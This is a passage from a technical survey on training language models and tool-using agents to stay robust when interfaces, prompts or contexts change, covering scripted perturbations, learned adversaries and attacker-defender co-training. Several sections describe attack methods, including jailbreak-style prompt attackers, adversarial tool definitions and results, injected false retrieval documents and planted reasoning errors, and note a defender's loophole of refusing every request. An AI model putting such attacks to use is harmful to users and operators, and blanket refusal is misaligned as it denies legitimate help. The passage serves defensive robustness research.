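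So training against the attacker barely improved robustness to wording, because wording changes had hardly reduced performance in the first place. It did not improve robustness to distractors, although they made up three eighths of the training data. Zhou and colleagues suggest that telling apart tools with the same name depends more on a model's capacity than on its training data. The script left out the changes that later proved most harmful in tests by Liu, Tan and colleagues, such as merging a whole domain's tools into one.

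Zhou and colleagues report that training on more altered data reduces losses on both metadata and wording, but their results show this trend only for metadata. The metadata loss falls from 45.0 points with clean data to 36.4 with half the data altered and 33.1 with all of it altered. The corresponding losses for wording are 2.0, 4.9 and 0.9 points, which show no trend. Overall, the half-altered and fully altered versions performed about equally, so keeping half of the data clean reduced performance very little in this experiment.

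### Robustness to errors that were never in training

The most surprising result is that the loss caused by runtime errors fell from 31.5 points to 23.1 with fully altered data, even though neither model's training data included these errors. The 95% confidence intervals extend about seven points either side of each figure, largely because there were only 199 clean tasks, so they overlap. A paired test can detect smaller differences because both models were given the same tasks, and it puts the probability of a difference this large arising by chance below one in a thousand. But neither calculation accounts for random variation between training runs, and only one model was trained with each recipe.

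The result is less striking when compared with Qwen2.5-3B before any tool training, which lost 23.7 points to runtime errors. Training on clean data increased this loss, and training on altered data brought it back to where it started. In absolute accuracy, about half of the nine-point improvement over clean training recovers accuracy that clean training had reduced, and the rest is a gain over the untrained model.

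Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to more persistent retrying. After an error, the model trained on clean data failed on 808 of 1,194 tasks. In 380 of these it made no further call and typically told the user to try again later. The model trained on altered data failed on 702 tasks and made no further call in about 240 of them. It therefore gave up about 140 fewer times but made about 34 more wrong calls. These results fit the retrying explanation, but they would also fit if the model had become more willing to call a tool in any situation.

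Retrying more is not always better. One of the errors is for invalid or expired user credentials. A sensible agent might ask for new ones, but the benchmark gives credit only for repeating the correct call. Retrying is also less effective when a fault lasts. Successful recoveries fell from 47.7% to 14.6% when Zhou and colleagues let a timeout recur up to three times instead of once.

They also tested transfer more directly by removing the metadata types from training. One model trained only on wording and distractor changes, and another trained on all three groups. Both used the same number of examples and training steps.

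| Training data | Accuracy on metadata changes |
|---|---|
| Clean | 18.8% |
| Wording and distractors | 23.0% |
| Wording, distractors and metadata | 30.3% |

A little over a third of the total gain thus came without any practice on metadata. The gain of 4.2 points has a 95% interval from 1.6 to 6.8. That interval may be too narrow, because the 696 test cases are variants of at most 148 tasks and so are not independent. Accuracy is also a safer measure of the result than the loss relative to clean tasks. That loss shrank by 6.2 points, but 2.0 of those points came from the model doing slightly worse on clean tasks.

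### A script can teach a new shortcut

An experiment by Tajdini and colleagues shows that the choice of changes in the script matters a great deal. They started from the same ToolRL recipe and replaced tool names with neutral labels such as "function_01". Their script then added a degraded copy of every tool, which might be described as slower or deprecated, and shuffled the list of tools. They tested on 13 types of disturbance adapted from Zhou and colleagues, none of which appeared in training.

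On Qwen2.5-3B, average accuracy under these disturbances was 40.6% after ordinary ToolRL training and 54.2% after training on the altered interfaces. Much of this difference comes from the neutral labels, which a small program also substitutes for the real names during testing. Neutral labels alone raised the ordinary model's accuracy to 49.5%. On the newer Qwen3.5-4B, neutral labels alone lowered accuracy from 76.4% to 73.4%, and training on altered interfaces raised it to 79.7%.

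They then varied the script and tested the 3B model on requests for a cheaper or faster tool. It scored 53.6% with twins and shuffling, and 48.1% with shuffling alone. With a single near-duplicate tool in place of both, it scored 43.7%, below the 46.0% of the model trained on ordinary interfaces. This narrow script had replaced one shortcut with another, as the model had learned to choose tools by their position in the list. It was right 70.8% of the time when the correct tool came first and 16.5% when the more expensive one did.

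All three of these runs included an extra training term that compares the model's choices under two versions of the same interface and penalises the model for giving equivalent tools different probabilities. Without this term, the score with twins and shuffling was 51.7%. The average gain across all the unfamiliar disturbances was 1.9 points on the 3B model and 1.0 on the 4B model, from one training run each.

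The newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, also had much less room to improve. Before training, it scored 84.2% on the original interface and 83.1% when a cheaper or faster tool was available and the request asked for it. Yet in Zhou and colleagues' tests, the larger Qwen3.5-9B lost 41 points when the metadata changed. The test sets differ, and Tajdini and colleagues ran the 4B model with reasoning switched on and in its own tool-calling format. The large losses on metadata may therefore depend as much on how researchers run a model as on how developers trained it.

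### Demonstrations or rewards

Zhou and colleagues also tested a model trained on clean demonstrations, using the same base model as ToolRL. Its score dropped about as much as that of ToolRL, the reinforcement-learning version, on tests of wording, distractors and metadata, with differences of no more than about four points. But after a runtime error it succeeded only about 2% of the time, compared with 32% for ToolRL. The base model succeeded 37% of the time without either kind of training, so imitation had almost erased its ability to recover from these errors.

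*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) also reports an advantage for reinforcement learning when a familiar tool changes. On two changed tools, a model trained with reinforcement learning kept 92% and 93% of its original accuracy, while a model given 800 steps of supervised training kept 63% and 69%. These ratios overstate the advantage because the supervised model started with much higher accuracy, about 82% compared with 54% (calculated from the ratios). After the change, the supervised model was still slightly ahead, scoring 52% and 57% on the two tools, while the reinforcement learning model scored about 50% on both.

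Supervised training can also repair the damage if the demonstrations vary. Tajdini and colleagues worked with AgentLM-7B, an older agent that shops on a simulated website using two actions, "search" and "click". Renaming them "find" and "press" cut its average reward from 78.9 to 5.5. The researchers then trained a copy to match the original's behaviour under neutral and reshuffled labels, and the copy earned 76.0 with "find" and "press". When they swapped the names "search" and "click", both the original and the copy earned no reward.

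None of these experiments trains one model both ways on the same scripted changes. The case for reinforcement learning is strongest when the agent has to react to something unexpected, and weak when only the format changes.

### When phrasings pull in different directions

*ACLArena* uses a single template because of the concern that mixed formats fragment the training signal. Sadrieh's master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), tested this concern for prompt templates. Sadrieh fine-tuned four models on 48 datasets, each with several human-written templates, and tested them on 11 datasets whose tasks were absent from training.

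Sadrieh computed a separate gradient for each phrasing of the same examples. A gradient has one entry for every parameter, and in Llama-3.2-1B, at least two phrasings gave entries with opposite signs for 57% of the parameters. Averaging the gradients, as ordinary training does, cancelled about a fifth of their size. The conflict was greatest in the early layers of the network.

The 57% figure overstates the conflict, because it counts a parameter if any two phrasings push it in opposite directions, however slightly. If five phrasings pushed each parameter up or down at random, 94% of parameters would show a conflict. The gradients also had an average cosine similarity of 0.54, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The gradients from different phrasings therefore mostly agree, and the conflict is a moderate drawback of training on several phrasings.

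Sadrieh's remedy borrows a technique for merging separately trained models. In the version called Prompt-TIES, each update takes three steps:

1. For each phrasing, set the smallest 20% of the gradient's entries to zero.
2. For each parameter, add up the remaining entries and take the sign of the total.
3. Average only the entries with that sign.

Suppose five phrasings give one parameter the values +0.4, +0.3, +0.2, −0.1 and −0.3, and the first step keeps them all. The ordinary average is +0.1. The total is positive, so Prompt-TIES averages only the three positive values and gets +0.3. A second version, Prompt-DARE, drops entries at random in the first step and scales up the rest. Both versions have to keep the gradients for all the phrasings in memory at once.

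The target was how much a model's score on a single example varies across phrasings. Sadrieh argues that this variance matters more than the gap between the best and worst template, because a template that suits one example often fails on another. On average, a fixed ranking of templates left 54% of the spread within examples unexplained. Hua, Tang and colleagues found the same effect, with verdicts on individual examples flipping while the averages stayed stable.

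On the two small models, where all parameters were trained, gradient merging roughly halved this variance. It reduced accuracy somewhat on Llama-3.2-1B but not on Qwen3-0.6B. Accuracy on the worst template did not reliably improve. On the two models with 8 billion parameters, the advantage disappeared. Sadrieh trained those with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest unchanged, and suspects that LoRA updates do not combine well parameter by parameter. Because model size and training method changed together, it is unclear which was responsible.

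The variance measure includes only examples that the model gets right under at least one phrasing, so an example that goes from sometimes right to always wrong drops out of the measure. This can make the model look more robust. Sadrieh inspected six highly variable examples by hand, and in one of them the model trained with Prompt-TIES was wrong under every phrasing. It is unclear how often this happened overall, but it could explain part of the improvement on Llama-3.2-1B, where accuracy fell.

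### Arranging the templates

Sadrieh found that the simplest method, shuffling all the templates and examples together, was hard to beat on accuracy. It raised the average score by 1.4 to 4.1 points over single-template training, depending on the model. Putting every phrasing of an example into the same batch tended to do worst among the multi-template methods. With a fixed batch size, this leaves room for fewer distinct examples, and it combines the conflicting gradients in one update. Using one template per batch was best on Llama-3.2-1B but no better than shuffling on the other models.

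Training on more templates helped, with diminishing returns. Even when Sadrieh used earlier results to select the best single template for each dataset, the model performed worse than one trained on the full set of templates. The two small models had the same best template on only about 30% of datasets.

Two methods that reward consistency directly did less well. One penalised differences between the model's output probabilities under different phrasings. On the Llama models it made outputs more consistent for familiar tasks and templates, but the benefit disappeared on new ones. On both Qwen models it did worse than training on a single template. The other method trained the network to form similar internal representations of the same example under different phrasings. This worked just after the answer, where Sadrieh applied it, but had little effect at the end of the prompt, where the model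 starts to write. Applying it at the end of the prompt instead made the representations there more similar but improved neither accuracy nor robustness.

This seems at odds with the small gains Tajdini and colleagues got from their own consistency term. Their test was easier in one respect, because the model still had to choose and call tools, whereas Sadrieh's models faced new kinds of task. Tajdini's term also compares the probabilities of equivalent actions instead of the exact words of the output, so the comparison still makes sense when a tool's name changes.

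### Is it the variety or the extra training?

Sadrieh's multi-template runs took several times as many training steps as the single-template ones, so the extra steps might explain some of the gain. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) control for this in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*. They rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true/false statements, fill-in-the-blank sentences and open questions. Three paraphrases in each of the four formats gave 142,104 items. Human annotators judged that 92% of a sample of the rewrites preserved the intended answer.

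A model solves a format if it answers at least two of the three paraphrases correctly. The table shows results for GLM4-9B after supervised fine-tuning.

| Training data | Relative size | Solved in at least one format | Solved in all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.7% | 12.1% |
| Multiple choice only | 1.9 | 81.6% | 12.1% |
| 30% of questions in all formats, chosen at random | 1.9 | 90.4% | 17.0% |
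| 30% in all formats, chosen for inconsistency | 1.9 | 90.2% | 17.8% |
| All questions in all formats | 4.0 | 92.2% | 19.6% |

The second, third and fourth rows use equal amounts of data. Extra multiple-choice practice left the share of questions solved in all four formats unchanged, while variety raised it by about five points, so the benefit came from the variety. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, with 6.7% before training, 6.8% after extra multiple-choice practice and 13.0% after random expansion of 30% of the questions.

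Expanding only 10% of the questions raised GLM4-9B to 16.2%, so a designer can keep most of the data in its original format. Choosing the questions on which the untrained model was least consistent helped a little on GLM4-9B but not reliably on Llama. This selection is a small step towards an adaptive attacker, but it happens only once, before training. Larger models score higher before training and still improve. GLM4-32B solved 26.0% of questions in all four formats before training and 31.1% after training on everything.

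The share solved in at least one format is a less useful measure, because random guessing solves about half of the true/false versions. Liu, Zheng and colleagues define robustness as the share solved in all four formats divided by the share solved in at least one, so lucky guesses affect robustness too.

All four test formats appeared in the varied training data, while the multiple-choice control was trained on only one of them. The comparison shows that training on a format helps with new questions in that format, but it gives little evidence about formats absent from training. On BIG-Bench Hard, a separate set of reasoning problems, full multi-format training raised GLM4-9B's scores by only 0.9 points on multiple choice, 0.1 on true/false and 1.2 on open questions. Extra multiple-choice training raised the first two scores more, by 1.7 and 0.5 points, but lowered the score on open questions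 by 1.1.

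## How is a learned attacker trained alongside the model?

A learned attacker is a model with parameters of its own, φ, which training adjusts to make the downstream model fail. The script's fixed distribution *P* gives way to a distribution *A*φ(*x*) that depends on the input and shifts as training proceeds. The two models then pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

maximise over θ, minimise over φ:  E over x ~ D, τ ~ Aφ(x) of [ s(θ, x, τ) ]

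Co-training approximates a solution by updating each model in turn against the other's current version. It also avoids some of the search that makes worst-case training compute-intensive. A trained attacker can use what it learned from earlier requests to propose a damaging schema straight away, instead of trying every schema on every request. However, the designer has to train a second model, and each model's task changes whenever the other improves.

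### Changing what an agent observes

The theory comes from reinforcement learning for control, where the attacker alters the sensor readings of a simulated robot. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) defined the setting, called a state-adversarial Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor γ for future rewards, and probabilities *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) of moving from state *s* to state *s*′ after action *a*. The state-adversarial version adds a set *B*(*s*) of observations that the attacker may show in place of *s*. Each step runs as follows:

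1. The attacker sees the true state *s* and picks an observation *ŝ* from *B*(*s*).
2. The agent sees only *ŝ* and picks an action *a* with probability π(*a* | *ŝ*).
3. The environment moves on from the true state *s*, not from *ŝ*.
4. The agent receives a reward *r*, and the attacker receives −*r*.

Format changes fit this description. Renaming the thermostat's tools changes what the language model reads but not the thermostat itself. *B*(*s*) would contain every valid way of presenting the same situation.

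Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, built a training method on a lemma from the earlier paper. If the agent's policy stays fixed, finding the best attacker is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, because the agent is simply part of the attacker's environment. The attacker's "action" is the observation it shows, and the agent's response merges with the environment's into a single transition rule:

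p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σ over a of π(a | ŝ) · p(s′ | s, a)

The attacker's reward is the negative of the agent's expected reward, with a large penalty for showing the agent anything outside *B*(*s*). Any standard algorithm can train the attacker. The attacker only has to observe what the agent does, so it needs no access to the agent's weights or gradients.

A small grid game shows how much damage an attacker can do. The agent earns +1 for reaching a target, which ends the game, and −1 each time it enters a trap. Its policy is a lookup table with one move for each cell, and without interference the agent walks to the target. The attacker may report the agent's position as any of the four neighbouring cells.

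Suppose the agent stands directly below a trap. Its table lists "right" for this cell and "up" for the cell to the left. If the attacker reports the cell to the left as the agent's position, the agent moves up into the trap. The attacker can choose among the moves that the table lists for neighbouring cells, and it can plan several moves ahead. With γ = 0.9, an attacker that can return the agent to the trap every second step earns 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or about 5.3, counted from the first hit. The attacker would earn −1 if it let the agent reach the target.

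The optimal attacker that Zhang and colleagues computed for their grid traps the agent in such a loop, so the agent never reaches the target. Because the agent uses a lookup table instead of a neural network, the failure shows that the policy itself is fragile, not that a network misread its input.

### Why memory helps

Suppose the attacker stays fixed and the agent learns. The agent can no longer be sure where it is, because several cells can produce the same report. Its problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, in which earlier observations and actions help the agent work out the true state. For the grid, Zhang and colleagues used an existing solver to find a policy with eight internal memory states. This policy earned almost the full reward against the attacker that had defeated the lookup table.

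Memory should matter less for format changes. The grid attacker gives false information, which a valid format change never does. If no observation can stand for two different states, an agent can in principle translate each observation back into its true state and act as it did before, without memory. Memory may still help in practice because a format usually lasts for a whole episode. For example, the agent can learn from an error message after its first thermostat call how to write the second.

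### Alternating updates

Zhang and colleagues call their method alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). In each round, the program freezes the attacker, collects episodes in which the attacker disturbs the agent's observations, and updates the agent to raise its reward. It then freezes the agent, collects new episodes, and updates the attacker to lower that reward. Both updates use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change a policy. The attacker outputs a number to add to each sensor reading, and the program clips the result to the allowed range.

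They tested the method on four simulated robots. For each combination of robot and training method, they trained 21 agents, attacked each one in six ways, and reported the agent with median robustness. The table gives that agent's reward under the most damaging attack. The smoothness penalty discourages an agent from acting differently on nearly identical observations. The agents with memory use a recurrent network called an LSTM.

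| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 636 | 1,086 | −660 | −872 |
| Memory only | 784 | 1,259 | −886 | −513 |
| Smoothness penalty only | 1,076 | 2,908 | 3,028 | 2,511 |
| Learned attacker | 976 | 2,213 | 2,170 | 33 |
| Learned attacker and memory | 1,224 | 3,219 | 2,485 | 716 |
| Learned attacker, memory and penalty | 1,772 | 3,239 | 4,806 | 3,765 |

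Training an agent without memory against the learned attacker made it less robust than the smoothness penalty did on all four robots. Training against the attacker worked best when combined with both memory and the penalty. The difference was largest on Ant, whose observations contain 111 numbers, compared with 11 to 17 for the other robots. The combination lowered Ant's clean performance only slightly, from 5,687 to 5,359, while HalfCheetah's fell from 7,117 to 6,157.

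The smoothness penalty has no direct equivalent for formats because it assumes that similar observations call for similar actions. In text, a small edit such as changing "on" to "off" can call for a different action. The nearest counterpart is Tajdini and colleagues' consistency term, which avoids this problem by applying only to interfaces already known to be equivalent.

### Doing without a separate attacker

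Alternation takes a lot of computation because the agent and the attacker each need new episodes against the other's current version. ATLA used 10 million steps on HalfCheetah, while ordinary PPO used 5 million. Alternation also works poorly with off-policy algorithms, which save computation by learning from stored experience, because much of that experience came from earlier versions of the agent.

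Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, remove the attacker's separate training. Because the attacker's reward is minus the agent's, its expected future reward is also minus the agent's. The agent already learns to estimate its own future reward, and the same estimate shows how much each misleading observation would cost. The method can therefore compute an attacker directly:

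ν(ŝ | s) ∝ p(ŝ | s) · exp( −V(s, ŝ) / α )

Here *p* is a uniform distribution over the allowed observations, and *V*(*s*, *ŝ*) is the agent's expected future reward when the true state is *s* but the agent reads *ŝ*. The constant α controls how strongly the attacker favours damaging observations.

In the earlier example, the model succeeds 90% of the time in format A, 80% in B and 30% in C. Under the formula with α = 0.2, the attacker would pick C about 88% of the time, B 7% and A 4%. With α = 1, it would pick C about 46% of the time, B 28% and A 25%. The choice approaches uniform sampling as α grows and the worst case as α shrinks towards zero, so a designer could use α to choose a compromise between the average and worst-case objectives.

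One version of the method trains a network to imitate this distribution. The other picks approximately the worst observation with a fixed probability and a random one otherwise. Nakanishi and colleagues compared both versions to alternating training. They trained the agent with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm. Most of the runs below that use an attacker also use the smoothness penalty. Each score is the median agent's lowest average reward under any of the attacks.

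| Training | Steps (millions) | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLA with PPO | 10–20 | 3,504 | 1,806 | 2,359 | 2,408 |
| Alternating, SAC agent | 5.5–13 | 1,823 | 3,198 | 1,343 | −354 |
| Penalty only, SAC agent | 0.5–3 | 2,026 | 2,947 | 5,180 | 68 |
| Computed attacker, imitated | 0.5–3 | 3,584 | 2,986 | 4,981 | 2,757 |
| Computed attacker, near-worst | 0.5–3 | 4,647 | 3,212 | 3,442 | 1,487 |

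The near-worst version beat alternation with an SAC agent on all four robots and used a fraction of the steps. Nakanishi and colleagues suggest that explicit alternation requires a delicate balance between the two learners, and that a softer attacker makes this balance easier to reach. But the penalty alone did best on Walker2d, and a PPO agent with only that penalty scored 3,196 on Ant, higher than any method in the table. Hopper is a poor test because an SAC agent with no robustness training scored 2,979 on it.

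Collecting all of Ant's training data with disturbed observations made the agent too pessimistic, so training broke down. An equal mix of clean and disturbed observations generally worked well. Zhou and colleagues trained the language model ToolRL-DR-Mixed on about the same mix, with half of its data altered.

### Changing the hidden states

An attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount the way it can raise a sensor reading by 0.01. *Same Question, Different Words* (Fu and Barez, 2025) avoids this problem by changing the language model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer produces for every token in the prompt. Its method, Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing (LAP), adds a disturbance δ to the hidden states at one layer, and the later layers process the result as though the prompt had been worded differently.

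The idea came from measurements on Llama-2-13b-chat, using 100 requests with ten paraphrases each. The paraphrase that led to the worst response tended to have hidden states unusually far from those of the original request. Distance and loss of quality had a rank correlation of 0.36, so distance is a usable but weak guide to which paraphrases will worsen the response.

LAP therefore looks for the largest disturbance that seems to preserve the meaning. Let *J*(δ) be the model's loss on the reference answer, which is low when the model considers that answer likely. In the inner loop, the model stays fixed and the attacker solves

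maximise over δ:  ‖δ‖   subject to   |J(δ) − J(0)| ≤ ε

The constraint stands in for "same meaning", on the reasoning that a faithful paraphrase should not make the right answer much less likely. To enforce it, Fu and Barez use a Lagrangian, which turns the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ:

L(δ, λ) = −‖δ‖ + λ · ( |J(δ) − J(0)| − ε )

The inner loop alternates between changing δ to lower *L* and adjusting λ. If ε is 0.05 and the current disturbance has raised the loss by 0.02, λ falls and the disturbance can grow. If the loss has risen by 0.09, λ increases until the penalty shrinks the disturbance. The outer loop then freezes δ and updates the model to lower its loss with the disturbance in place. Some steps use ordinary fine-tuning instead. When Fu and Barez removed those steps, the average win rate fell from 17.9% to 11.4%.

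Unlike the others, this attacker gets no reward for making the model fail. The constraint even rules out large failures. If renaming a field makes a model fail badly, its loss rises far beyond ε, and LAP excludes the disturbance equivalent to that renaming, even though the meaning hasn't changed. The constraint can also allow a change of meaning that the model overlooks. For example, a model that ignores units would have the same loss whether the thermostat's description specified Celsius or Fahrenheit.

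### Small gains on a small test

Fu and Barez measured the worst-case win rate. For each request, they took the phrasing whose response did worst against a response from GPT-4, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Added paraphrases | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
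| Consistency across paraphrases | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Hidden-state attacker without the meaning constraint | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| LAP | 2.0 | 1.6 | 4.0 |

LAP improved on ordinary fine-tuning by about 0.5 to 4 points. Training on 10,000 real paraphrases did about as well as LAP on Mistral-7B, and training for consistency across those paraphrases did better on Llama-3-8B. LAP was clearly ahead only on Llama-2-13B.

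Even that lead is based on very little data. The test for Llama-2-13B used 40 requests, so a gain of 4 points amounts to fewer than two requests. LAP's own score on Llama-3-8B was 2.0% in the main comparison and 5.0% in the ablation experiments, a gap as large as most of the differences between methods. LAP's most certain advantage is that it needs no paraphrases, so no one has to write and check them.

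### Does a hidden-state change match any real format?

The test requests were real paraphrases, so any gain carried over from hidden states to text. Changes to a tool schema are harder. When an attacker merges the heating tools into "execute", the prompt has different tokens in a different order, while LAP only shifts the numbers at existing positions. The correct output also changes, from a call to "set_thermostat" to a call to "execute", but LAP trains the model to give the same reference answer under every disturbance. A hidden-state attacker of this kind gives the model no practice in writing the new call.

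Evidence from other models also suggests that training against numerical disturbances gives limited protection. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) covers models that score text, such as search rerankers and reward models. Training with projected gradient descent, which searches for damaging numerical changes, did not reliably protect them against inserted content. This result bears on LAP only indirectly, because inserting content is not a format change. Training on paraphrases also gave weak and inconsistent gains, so real text is not automatically a better source of training examples.

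### Language models that rewrite the input

A language model acting as the attacker can write changes that are not on any list, and it produces text that the downstream model could encounter. Two recent systems come from safety research, where the downstream model is called the defender. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains a chat model, and *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent that uses tools. Two others concern answer quality. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues, 2026) trains models to solve problems despite errors in their context, and *ATM* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) trains a model that answers questions from retrieved documents.

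| System | What the attacker sees | What it may change | Attacker's reward | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | A goal and any earlier replies | The whole prompt | A judge's scores for the reply and the prompt | The two models switch every 10 steps |
| Wang and colleagues | A scenario, an intent and the environment | The request, tool definitions and tool results | Minus the defender's average reward | Both models learn from the same attempts |
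| Li and colleagues | A problem and part of a correct solution | A short stretch of the solution | 1 if the final answer is wrong | Two roles alternate in one network |
| Zhu and colleagues | A question and retrieved documents | False documents, plus a scripted shuffle | The answering model's uncertainty about the right answer | Attacker first, then answering model, for three rounds |

All four attackers can change content as well as form, so their scores are weak evidence about format robustness. The training methods are still relevant to an attacker that changes formats.

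### Rewards that close loopholes

Bullwinkel and colleagues train the attacker and defender in alternating phases, both with GRPO. While the attacker trains, the defender stays fixed, and GRPO compares several prompts the attacker wrote for the same goal. While the defender trains, the attacker stays fixed. The defender's reward is one minus the judge's score for the attack, so it is highest when the attack fails completely.

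If the defender were rewarded only for resisting attacks, it could get the maximum reward by refusing every request. Each batch therefore also contains ordinary requests, which the defender is rewarded for answering helpfully. If half of a batch is ordinary, a defender that refuses everything averages 0.5, while one that resists 90% of attacks and fully answers 95% of ordinary requests averages 0.925. Helpfulness stayed high in every version of the training that Bullwinkel and colleagues tried.

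Wang and colleagues close the same loophole within each task. The defender receives +1 or −1 for safety and a separate +1 or −1 for whether it completes the legitimate part of the request. A defender that abandons a task because one tool result looks suspicious gets only half the credit.

Training on format changes already penalises refusal, because the model must still take the right action after the change. A model that refuses to set the thermostat gets no reward. Training on ordinary inputs still helps protect performance on them, but it isn't needed to prevent refusal. A more serious loophole is that the attacker could win by making the task impossible, for example by deleting the temperature from the request.

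Bullwinkel and colleagues' judge multiplies its scores on several criteria, so a zero on any one of them makes the whole reward zero. A format attacker's reward could likewise multiply a failure score by a validity score, so that a failure counts only if the change passes the validity check. Adding the two scores would be less safe, because the attacker could make up for a low validity score by causing more failures.

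### An attacker that always wins

The direct opposition of rewards creates another problem. If an attacker's reward is minus the defender's average reward, the best possible task is one on which every attempt fails, and GRPO learns nothing from such a task. Wang and colleagues therefore weight each task by the spread of the defender's rewards on it. If σᵢ is the standard deviation of the rewards on task *i*, its weight is

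wᵢ = 1 + λ · (σᵢ − mean σ) / (largest |σ − mean σ|)

The parameter λ controls the strength of the weighting. With λ = 0.5 and success rates of 90%, 80%, 30% and 2% for formats A to D, the weights would be 0.93, 1.20, 1.36 and 0.50. Format D would still earn the attacker the highest reward, but it would have the smallest weight in the updates to both models. Koyluoglu's method for choosing mathematics problems favours a high spread for the same reason, but it changes which problems the model attempts rather than their weights.

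### Giving the attacker a head start

Early in training, the attacker may instead fail too often. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the defender dominates when both models start untrained, because blocking weak attacks is easier than finding strong ones. With almost no successful attacks, neither model has much to learn from. The researchers therefore train the attacker alone first, using reinforcement learning against a fixed model.

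Without this head start, attack success against the finished defender rose from 4.9% to 7.1% on one benchmark and from 22% to 32% on another. The second difference is uncertain, since results without the head start had a standard deviation of 17 points across three runs. Switching between attacker and defender after every step instead of every ten made little difference on most measures.

Some attackers need demonstrations before reinforcement learning can begin. The attacker in *AgentSafeEvo* must write a request, a set of tools and the results those tools return, all consistent with each other. The untrained model could not do this reliably, so Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned it on about 10,000 adversarial tasks and 10,000 ordinary ones. *CoER* (2026) uses supervised training because its attacker receives a reward only at the end of a long exchange. Each demonstration shows an attack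 that eventually succeeded, along with the failed attempts that came before, so the attacker also learns how to revise.

A format attacker that chooses from the 32 schemas built by Liu, Tan and colleagues could be trained without demonstrations, because every schema is already valid. An attacker that writes new schemas freely would probably need them. Either kind may also end up repeating the same few changes, as the attacker trained by Bullwinkel and colleagues did. *CoER* trains against past opponents as well as current ones.

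### Errors planted in a solution

The downstream model can need a head start too, and guided adversarial self-play (GASP), the method of Li and colleagues, provides one. Its training uses only mathematics problems that the model solves in four out of four attempts. One round goes as follows:

1. The model solves a problem correctly, and the program cuts the solution off at the start or after 25%, 50% or 75% of its length.
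2. The same model, prompted to act as a "polluter", rewrites roughly the next 10% of the solution so that it contains a plausible error.
3. The model returns to its ordinary prompt, reads the problem and the corrupted partial solution, and continues to a final answer.
4. A correct answer earns the solver 1 and the polluter 0, and a wrong answer does the reverse.

GRPO updates the two roles alternately, although they share parameters. The design largely avoids the validity issue, since the polluter never changes the problem itself and the original answer remains correct. An attacker on data formats could have similar limits, with the ability to rewrite tool names and layout but not the user's request.

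At first the solver nearly always follows the planted error, so many groups contain no successes. Li and colleagues address this by showing the model both the correct and the corrupted passages and asking it to write a short repair. They then train it to produce the repair when it sees only the corrupted version. They tested how well Qwen3-8B recovered from errors planted by GPT-5, which had not been used to plant errors in training.

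| Training | Recovered from planted errors |
|---|---|
| None | 14.7% |
| Self-play only | 44.4% |
| Self-play with repairs written by GPT-5 | 66.9% |
| Self-play with the model's own repairs | 98.7% |

Training the model on its own repairs worked better than training it on repairs from GPT-5, a much stronger model. Li and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, the immediate benefit of imitating a repair is proportional to the probability that the model already gives it. The model gave GPT-5's repairs a lower probability, so each update achieved less. Training on them also shifted the model's internal representations further and caused a larger drop in accuracy on a separate test of truthfulness.

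The same technique could work for tool schemas. A designer could give the model the thermostat's original and merged schemas together, ask for the correct call to "execute", and keep the calls that pass the execution check. The model would then learn to write those calls from only the merged schema.

Li and colleagues also tested questions with mild changes to wording, syntax and meaning, which come closer to format changes. On altered questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 22.1% to 96.3%. The starting score is barely above the 20% expected from guessing among five options, even though the model had answered most or all of the unaltered questions correctly on all four tries. In tests by Romanou and colleagues, typos lowered the older Llama-3.1-8B's score by only 9 points. Something besides the alterations, such as the way the answers were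 scored, may have reduced Qwen3-8B's starting score and inflated the gain.

### False documents in a shuffled list

ATM is the only one of the four systems that includes a pure format change. Its downstream model, called the generator, answers a question using a list of retrieved documents. The attacker, a separate language model, writes misleading documents and adds them to the list. A script then shuffles the list, which doesn't change the correct answer.

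Only the false documents involve learning. The attacker's reward is the generator's perplexity on the right answer after it reads a false document. Perplexity measures how unexpected the answer's tokens are. It is 2 if the generator gives each token a probability of one half, and 10 if it gives each a probability of one tenth. Of two unsuccessful documents, the one that came closer to working earns a higher reward, so the attacker can learn before it causes a wrong answer. That may be why Zhu and colleagues could start with an attacker that had a prompt but no prior training.

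For each question, the program pairs the document that caused the highest perplexity with the one that caused the lowest. The attacker then learns to prefer the more damaging document through direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. Next, the generator trains on the altered lists with the loss

loss = −log G(a | q, D′) + α · KL( G(· | q, D) ‖ G(· | q, D′) )

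where *q* is the question, *a* the right answer, *D* the original list and *D*′ the altered one. The first term rewards the right answer. The second penalises the generator for changing its answer probabilities when the list changes, much like the consistency terms that Tajdini and colleagues and Sadrieh tried.

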